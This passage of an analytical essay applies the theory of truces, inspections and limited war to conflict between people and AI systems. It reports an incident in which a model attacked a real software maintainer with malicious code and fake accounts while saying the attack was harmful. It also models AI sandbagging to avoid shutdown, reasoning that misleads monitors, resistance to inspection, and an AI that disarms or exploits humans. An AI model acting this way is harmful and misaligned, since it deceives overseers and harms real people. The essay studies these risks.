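The Israeli military's own inquiry, released in February 2025, found that this belief was widespread and wrong. Commanders had thought that, at worst, Hamas could invade through about eight points on the border, but it had more than sixty attack routes. Later intelligence indicated that Hamas had begun planning as early as 2017 and had come close to attacking three times before. An inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, found that the agency had received versions of the attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a real threat.

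Israel had therefore collected some of the right information but misjudged its importance. Analysts who thought Hamas was deterred could easily explain its quiet and dismiss the plan as too ambitious. The plan looks decisive in hindsight, but armed forces draw up many plans they never use, and a government that went to war whenever it found one would rarely keep a truce.

Officials watching an AI could face a similar choice. If they found a strategy for resisting shutdown in millions of pages of the AI's written reasoning, they would have to decide whether it was a real plan, an answer to somebody's question or an idea the AI had rejected.

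### What inspectors could observe

An AI leaves physical and digital traces, and some of them are easier to measure than a rebel army's morale or hidden weapons.

| What inspectors could observe | What they could learn | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How much computing power the AI has at known sites | Whether it has more elsewhere, and how well it uses what it has |
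| Power use | Whether a large site is running, and roughly how hard | What the machines are working on |
| Network traffic | Whether the AI is sending unusual amounts of data or contacting unexpected systems | The purpose of traffic that looks ordinary |
| Copies | The size of the AI's operation at known sites | Whether there are copies elsewhere, and whether any have changed |
| Test results | The abilities it displays | Abilities it does not display, and how it behaves outside tests |

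People have already detected misconduct by AI agents from network traffic. On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute found that agents in a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had already been going on for some time.

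Records of what an AI did can be more informative, if investigators search the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of its models' activity that found three break-ins to outsiders' systems. In August, the company found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of records the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. Anthropic controlled its models and kept the records, but inspectors would have to persuade an uncontrolled AI to hand over its records and then check that they were complete.

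Hardware is the easiest of these to count, but a count becomes less informative as software improves. Mohseni recommends that people also monitor how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems use still depends on human work. They could then tell if they were losing leverage, even when the AI had broken no rule.

None of these observations would reveal what the AI intended to do once it was stronger. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* makes a related distinction between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave if given the chance.

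### When a capable AI would hide its ability

An AI may have a reason to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. Experiments have shown that people can make language models do this.

Mohseni models when an AI would do so for its own reasons. In the model, some AIs are highly capable and some are misaligned, and the two traits are independent. People see an AI's test result and decide whether to halt it or let it continue. They would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell which capable AIs are misaligned and expect the average one to do more harm than good.

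A capable AI can hide its ability at some cost to itself. If the test detects this with probability *η*, and continuing is worth *V* to the AI, it hides whenever the cost is less than:

(1 − *η*)*V*

With a 30% chance of detection and a value of 100, the AI hides if it gives up less than 70 by doing so. If it gave up only 10, the chance of detection would have to be at least 90% to make honesty worthwhile.

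The result also holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common. Suppose people gain 10 from letting a weak AI continue and lose 40, on average, from letting a highly capable one continue. With a 30% chance of detection, people will let an AI continue after a poor test result only if at most 26% of AIs are highly capable. If 20% are, people would gain an average of 8 per AI if none hid its abilities. Concealment reduces this to 2.4, because the test misses highly capable AIs that make up 14% of the total.

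In this model, aligned AIs also hide their ability. An aligned AI would benefit people if it continued, but people would halt it if they knew its ability, because they could not distinguish it from a misaligned one. An AI that officials catch hiding its ability is therefore no more likely to be misaligned than any other highly capable AI. This result depends on how the model defines alignment, because an AI that cared about honesty, or about people's right to decide, might reveal its ability and accept being halted.

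People could make honesty more attractive by tolerating AIs that admit what they can do. Suppose people let an AI that reveals its abilities keep running within limits, an outcome it values at 40, and halt only the AIs they catch hiding theirs. With the same 30% chance of detection, the AI now hides its abilities only if the burden of hiding them is less than 30. Mohseni recommends against halting AIs based on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide. But people would gain from tolerating capable AIs only if the limits made them safe enough to live with.

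More tests would help if they detected concealment independently. Three such tests that each caught 30% of concealment would together catch about 66%, and the AI would hide only if the loss was below about 34. Tests that look for the same signs would add much less.

### What an AI says and what it does

The most detailed evidence on whether an AI's statements predict its conduct comes from the incident that UK AISI discovered in July. While trying to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment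 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that these actions caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary it used to remember its earlier work, adding up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

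After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its behaviour hardly changed. Even with all sixteen edits, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

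Mythos 5 often justified its conduct by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a project file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model was probably biased towards finishing its task, although they cannot be sure.

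Mythos 5 could give the right answer to a direct question and act against that answer during a long task. An AI could therefore break a promise without having lied when it made it. If a negotiator asked such a model whether it would respect a truce, it might say yes and sound sincere, but that answer might have little influence on its later behaviour. This is an inference, because the study tested judgements about harm rather than promises. It is still a good reason to give an AI's promises little weight until people have seen it keep similar ones when doing so made its task harder.

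Explicit instructions reduced attacks from all of the trials to 12%. That rate would still be too high for a truce that covered many copies. If ten copies each faced such a situation once, with an independent 12% chance of attacking, the chance that none would attack would be only 28%.

A larger test used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or fewer. But those models were much more likely to remark that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Their better behaviour might reflect better training, or it might appear only when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

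A rebel army that behaves well only because monitors are watching still keeps the truce while they stay. An AI that could never tell whether it was in a test might also behave well all the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. The drawback of this uncertainty is that an AI used to simulations may treat real people as part of one, as Mythos 5 did. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that the results it saw in the larger test were fabricated, so it is hard to know how it would act if it believed they were real.

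### Inspections that expose the inspected side

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), explains why rival states often cannot agree on better monitoring, even though it sounds like something both should want. An inspection that proves a state has not secretly armed may also reveal where its forces are and how to defeat them, so the state has to worry that its opponent will use this information to attack.

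In the model, one side can arm in secret and the other can attack or arm in response. A deal can work only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to make it unattractive, but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

A deal needs more monitoring when one side could arm quickly. Suppose an AI values having no deal at 0, keeping the deal at 1, and succeeding in a secret attempt to arm at 6. Making an attempt lowers its payoff by 0.1, and the attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next inspection. Inspectors would then need about a 44% chance of catching a failed attempt to deter the AI from trying. If the attempt had a 15% chance of succeeding, they would need about a 76% chance. An AI that could improve quickly would therefore have to accept much closer inspection than a rebel army that needs years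 to recruit.

More thorough inspections make the other condition harder to meet. Suppose an AI and a government are dividing a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The AI could get 0.5 by shutting the inspectors out and rearming, so it will not accept less. If inspections give the government a 60% chance of winning a war, it expects 0.48 from attacking. Together these add up to 0.98, so a deal is possible. If inspections raise the government's chance to 70%, it expects 0.56. The total is then 1.06, and no division will satisfy both sides. If a full inspection let the government shut the AI down with certainty and without damage, the government could take the whole prize, and the AI would have no reason to let the inspectors in.

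Coe and Vaynman use this argument to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other countries unsure whether the programmes had ended, which contributed to the American-led invasion of 2003. An AI with nothing to hide might resist inspection for the same reason, and a government might wrongly take its resistance as a sign that it was hiding something.

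States have had more success with limits they can check from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit than warships, because they are not large physical objects and look more like civilian technology. AI has the same problem, because the chips that run a hospital's scheduling system could also run an attack. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to give up valuable civilian uses to restrict military ones.

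This favours limits on large data centres and power supplies over limits on what an AI's software may contain. Inspectors could check some of those physical limits without learning how to disable the AI. They would be less useful against an AI that had spread over many small computers, and checking them would not reveal a sudden improvement in its software.

### Promises in readable code

In principle, people can check an AI's promise by examining the code and weights that determine what it does. This gives an AI one advantage over a rebel commander as a party to an agreement, since nobody can inspect a commander's mind.

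The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how cooperation can become possible when programs can read each other. In Salib and Goldstein's game, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give each 3,000. Each side could instead submit a program that reads the other's program and then chooses whether to attack. One such program attacks unless the other program is identical to it.

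If both sides submit this program, neither attacks and each gets 3,000. A side that submitted anything else would be attacked and get at most 1,000, so neither can gain by switching. This is true even though they play only once and no court enforces the agreement. Each side can believe the other's promise because the program that contains it also carries it out.

This method works only if each side can see the program the other will run and neither can replace its program afterwards. A government cannot submit itself as a program. It could put part of a bargain into software, such as an automatic payment, but a later government could still order an attack. Two copies of one AI could use the method much more easily, because they could confirm that their weights were identical without having to understand them. Readable code might therefore help AIs cooperate with each other more than with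 people.

To check whether an AI would keep a truce, people would need to understand its weights as well as read them. A large model has billions of weights, and none is labelled with its function. Goldstein lists the difficulty of interpreting AI systems among the reasons people and AIs might misjudge each other and go to war.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. This suggests that deeper access can help investigators find a hidden aim. But an uncontrolled AI might not provide its training data, and finding one planted aim is easier than showing that a model has no dangerous aims.

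Järviniemi and colleagues relied on less direct evidence in their investigation of Mythos 5, mainly the model's behaviour, answers and written reasoning. They acknowledge that the answers and reasoning come from the model under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them. They showed that its statements and conduct did not match, but could only suggest that its training had favoured finishing tasks. This is far from being able to read a model's code and know that it will keep a promise in an untested situation.

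Written reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents, because Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Even with perfect interpretability, inspecting an AI would conflict with keeping it secure. Inspectors with a copy of its weights could run the AI themselves and search for its weaknesses. An AI that feared this might agree to answer only narrow questions about its weights, perhaps through an inspector both sides trusted. The inspector would also have to confirm that the AI was running those weights on every machine, and repeat the check whenever it changed them.

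## Shared interests and recognised limits on fighting

Enemies in a civil war have a lot in common because they are all people, and an AI would lack much of it. Human enemies may feel some sympathy for each other, and they need the same things, such as food, safety and a habitable environment. They have similar vulnerabilities, so each side knows what would hurt the other. They also recognise the same limits on fighting, such as a border or a rule against poison gas, often without discussing them.

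Governments and armed groups can tolerate each other without sympathy, as Myanmar's truce with the Wa and India's with the Naga rebels show. An AI's lack of sympathy for humans is therefore a weak objection to comparing it with armed groups. Any good objection has to rest on differences in needs, vulnerabilities or limits on fighting.

Common needs help limit fighting when both sides would lose by destroying the same thing. An AI and the people around it might both depend on a power grid, which would give each a reason to spare it. But they might also fight over the electricity if there was too little for both. An AI doesn't need clean water or breathable air, so it could poison a river that two human armies would both want to drink from.

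When two sides are vulnerable to the same weapons, each can answer an attack in kind. Goldstein points out that biological and chemical weapons may not harm an AI, so it could release a disease without risking the same kind of attack in return.

### How enemies agree on limits without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how enemies can settle on a limit without negotiating. They look for a focal point, a conspicuous line or rule that each can expect the other to respect. For example, when two people have to choose the same positive whole number without communicating, they tend to choose 1, although any other number would work as well if both chose it.

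A limit is much easier to recognise if it differs from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree. The great powers refrained from using poison gas against each other in the Second World War. A rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, but "no gas" needed no explanation. Similarly, an army that retreats to a river can convince its enemy that it will retreat no further. If it retreats a little beyond the river, there is no obvious place for it to stop.

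A limit can work even if it favours one side. The other side may accept it because, if it broke the limit, the two sides might not find a new one in time to stop the war from spreading.

Toleration needs limits too, because an armed group has to know roughly how much violence the government will put up with. The Wa truce relied on simple bans, such as one on arming dissidents. A cap on an AI's computing power would be harder to uphold, because a small breach looks much like compliance. A ban on AI-run chip factories would be clearer, more like a total ban on poison gas.

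### A choice between limited and total war

Goldstein uses a simple game to show why expectations matter. In the game, people and an AI are already in conflict, and each side chooses between a limited war and a total war, in which it tries to disable the other side completely.

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a total war** | 0.1 each | People 0.3, AI 0 |
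| **People fight a limited war** | People 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 each |

If the AI holds back, people get 0.4 by holding back too and 0.3 by fighting a total war. If the AI fights a total war, people get 0.1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs. Mutual restraint and mutual total war are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will choose it only if it is confident enough that the other will.

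Let *r* be the chance that the opponent holds back. Restraint is worth 0.4*r* on average, and total war is worth 0.3*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), so restraint is better when *r* is above 0.5. If total war against a restrained opponent were worth 0.38 instead of 0.3, *r* would have to be above about 0.83. If it were worth more than 0.4, total war would be better at any value of *r*, and the game would become the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein use. A focal point can make each side more confident that the other will hold back, but it cannot remove the temptation to attack if attacking a restrained opponent is worth more than mutual restraint.

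### Limits that an AI might not share

Goldstein argues that people and an AI would lack most of the focal points that have limited human wars. An army has a reason to spare enemy civilians and treat prisoners well because the enemy can harm its own civilians and captured soldiers. An AI may have no civilians, and nobody could take it prisoner in the usual sense. It may have no cities or farmland to protect, and no border where an advancing army could stop. Distance would offer people little protection, since a cyberattack does not weaken as it travels.

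Data centres can also be in cities, so bombing an AI's hardware could kill many people. Governments would have other options, such as cutting off the building's power, but they would find it harder to attack the AI without also attacking the city.

Teaching an AI about the laws of war would not solve all of this, because it could know exactly what a civilian is and still have none of its own to protect. Without civilians on the AI's side, people would have no obvious equivalent harm to inflict in return, and Goldstein argues that tit for tat, in which each side treats the other as it has been treated, needs one.

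Two sides can agree on limits to fighting even when they have very different things to lose, as India's army and the Naga militants have done in a truce with rules. People could respond to an AI's attack on a hospital with a different kind of harm, such as disabling a data centre. But it is hard to judge how many processors are equivalent to a hospital, and an AI that thought the response excessive might retaliate again, possibly before officials had decided whether the exchange was over.

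### Whether AIs recognise human limits and keep to them

Today's AIs learn from human writing, which often discusses borders, truces and rules of war, so they might recognise many of the same limits as people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than twenty models on games that reward players for making matching choices without communicating. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but people did clearly better on one set of multiple-choice questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. The models relied more on features such as how central an option was, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Asking them to pick the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to human levels or above.

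These scores measure how often models agree with each other, so a high score does not mean a person would have chosen the same answer. A bargaining game gives better evidence about coordination with people. The researchers matched an OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, against choices that university students had made when dividing disks on a board. Both players lost points if they disagreed about who should get a disk. The model rarely disagreed with the students' choices and did about as well as a program designed to cooperate.

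An AI can recognise a limit and still cross it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. All three treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but 95% of the games involved at least tactical nuclear use. The models were far more reluctant to start an all-out nuclear war, which is a much higher limit than the one human leaders have observed since 1945.

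A model's restraint also depended on its situation. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games with no deadline, but it escalated sharply when it was about to lose by a fixed date. In 86% of games, a random accident made a player's move more aggressive than intended, and the opponent could not tell it was accidental. A real AI or government could also break a limit by mistake, so both would need a way to explain themselves quickly.

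Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 crisis scenarios, with different countries making the decision. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Payne's models had more chances to use nuclear weapons, because each game lasted about 16 turns on average and both players made a decision every turn. But even a 2% chance at each decision would have led to nuclear use in only about 47% of games of that length. The role-play may explain some of the remaining difference, because it cast the models as rival leaders and told some of them that their opportunity might not come again.

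Jensen and colleagues also put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. Such inconsistency is a poor basis for an unspoken limit, which depends on each side predicting the other. The replays of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident are more worrying, because Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that its attack would harm a real person but carried on.

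### Building new limits

People could try to create the limits that are missing. One of Goldstein's suggestions, adapted from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" of what an AI would lose for each kind of attack. For example, an AI that destroyed a particular city might lose a particular cluster of computers.

Suppose an AI would gain 5 by disabling a city's power grid, and people have promised to destroy a cluster in response. If the AI values the cluster at 20 and thinks people have a 40% chance of destroying it, its expected loss is 8, so it leaves the grid alone. If it would lose only 10 because it has spare machines, its expected loss is 4, so it attacks. Announced penalties therefore depend on people being able to destroy something the AI cannot easily replace. People also have to know who attacked them, which the players in RAND's simulated attack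 on Los Angeles did not.

For a threat to work, its target must also believe it can escape the harm by complying, as Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. People could threaten an AI with the loss of its hardware or continued operation, much as a human government can be threatened with harm to its civilians, but only if they let the AI keep both when it behaved.

Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Schelling's account of the strait between Taiwan and mainland China shows why this might help. The strait made a stable line between the Communist and Nationalist governments partly because nobody could mistake an attack across the water for a small adjustment. A line through the island would have looked temporary. If an AI kept its hardware in Antarctica, both sides could easily distinguish that hardware from human cities, and people could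 strike it without killing city residents.

An AI might refuse to move to Antarctica because it would lose the protection that hardware in a city gets from having people living around it. If it did move, it might leave copies elsewhere, and then losing the territory would hardly matter. A sea border would also not make cyberattacks any easier to recognise. The territory would restrain the AI only if the AI kept something there that it needed and that people could reach.

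Goldstein proposes that having physical bodies might give AIs a reason to support limits on weapons, but an AI that could load a backup into another body would lose only a machine if its body were destroyed.

People could propose a limit without an AI's consent. Schelling imagines two people on a plane, one of whom says he would head for the highest hill if they ever had to find each other on the ground. If they later parachute out separately, the other will probably go there too, even if he hates climbing. A government could publish its limits now, and future AIs would probably learn about them in training. An AI would then know where to stop, but it would have a reason to stop there only if crossing the line could hurt it. Preparing for a limited conflict also has a drawback, because an opponent who expects limited fighting may be less afraid to start it.

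### When the AI is the stronger side

People could not enforce any of these limits against an AI too strong for them to hurt, a case Goldstein leaves out. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even a superintelligence indifferent to people might spare them because it would gain from what they produce.

This reverses the comparison with armed groups, because the AI is now in the state's position and decides whether to tolerate people. Governments usually tolerate armed groups because removing them would be too hard, whereas this AI could easily remove people but tolerates them because it finds them useful.

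In Thompson's model, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft at an acceptable cost, it buys the zinc. If they cannot, something else has to restrain it:

| Situation | Why the AI holds back | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several rival AIs | People who lose too much move to a rival and produce for it instead | The AIs collude, or people cannot leave |
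| One dominant AI | It collects more in the long run if people have a reason to keep producing | It is impatient, or would get more by using their resources itself |
| An AI with one chance to take what it wants | People produce very little unless it pays in advance | It can force them to work, or has no use for what they make |

The dominant AI would act like a settled ruler who taxes people instead of looting them, an idea that Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose the AI could either tax people 30 every period or seize 100 now, after which they would produce so little that it could take only 10 in each later period. If it values each period at 90% of the one before, taxing is worth 300 and looting is worth 190. At 50%, taxing is worth 60 and looting is worth 110. The AI prefers to tax if it values each period at more than about 78% of the one before.

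Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects a successor to replace it may not be patient.

A patient AI could be more dangerous if it no longer needed human work. If it could use people's land and electricity to produce 40 per period by itself, looting would be worth 460 to it and taxing 300, and greater patience would widen the gap. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, but as with trade, this protects people only while their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they live on.

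Rival AIs would not protect people either if none of them wanted human workers. Withholding production would also fail in that case. The idea is based on research into banditry in precolonial west-central Africa. In that version of the model, people make only enough to live on, so the AI has little to steal and pays in advance for more. If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay in advance as long as it values goods delivered later at 60% or more of goods delivered immediately. But the model lets the AI only steal, trade or ignore people, and a superintelligence might instead threaten them until they worked. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and argues that a patient AI would feed, educate and care for its slaves if that raised their output. People could survive this way for a very long time without being free.

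Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have. It would have little reason to steal, and people might pay it to limit accidental harm, such as pollution, but only if they had something it valued. An AI that wanted people's land but not their work could simply take the land.

An AI might also attack people because it feared them. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected this motive, and Thompson's model leaves it out. In the original tax example, suppose prosperous people had a 10% chance each period of permanently disabling the AI, and looting them would end the danger. Taxing would then be worth about 158 to the patient AI, less than the 190 it could get by looting. If it could disarm people using few resources, it would do even better by disarming them first and then taxing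 them.
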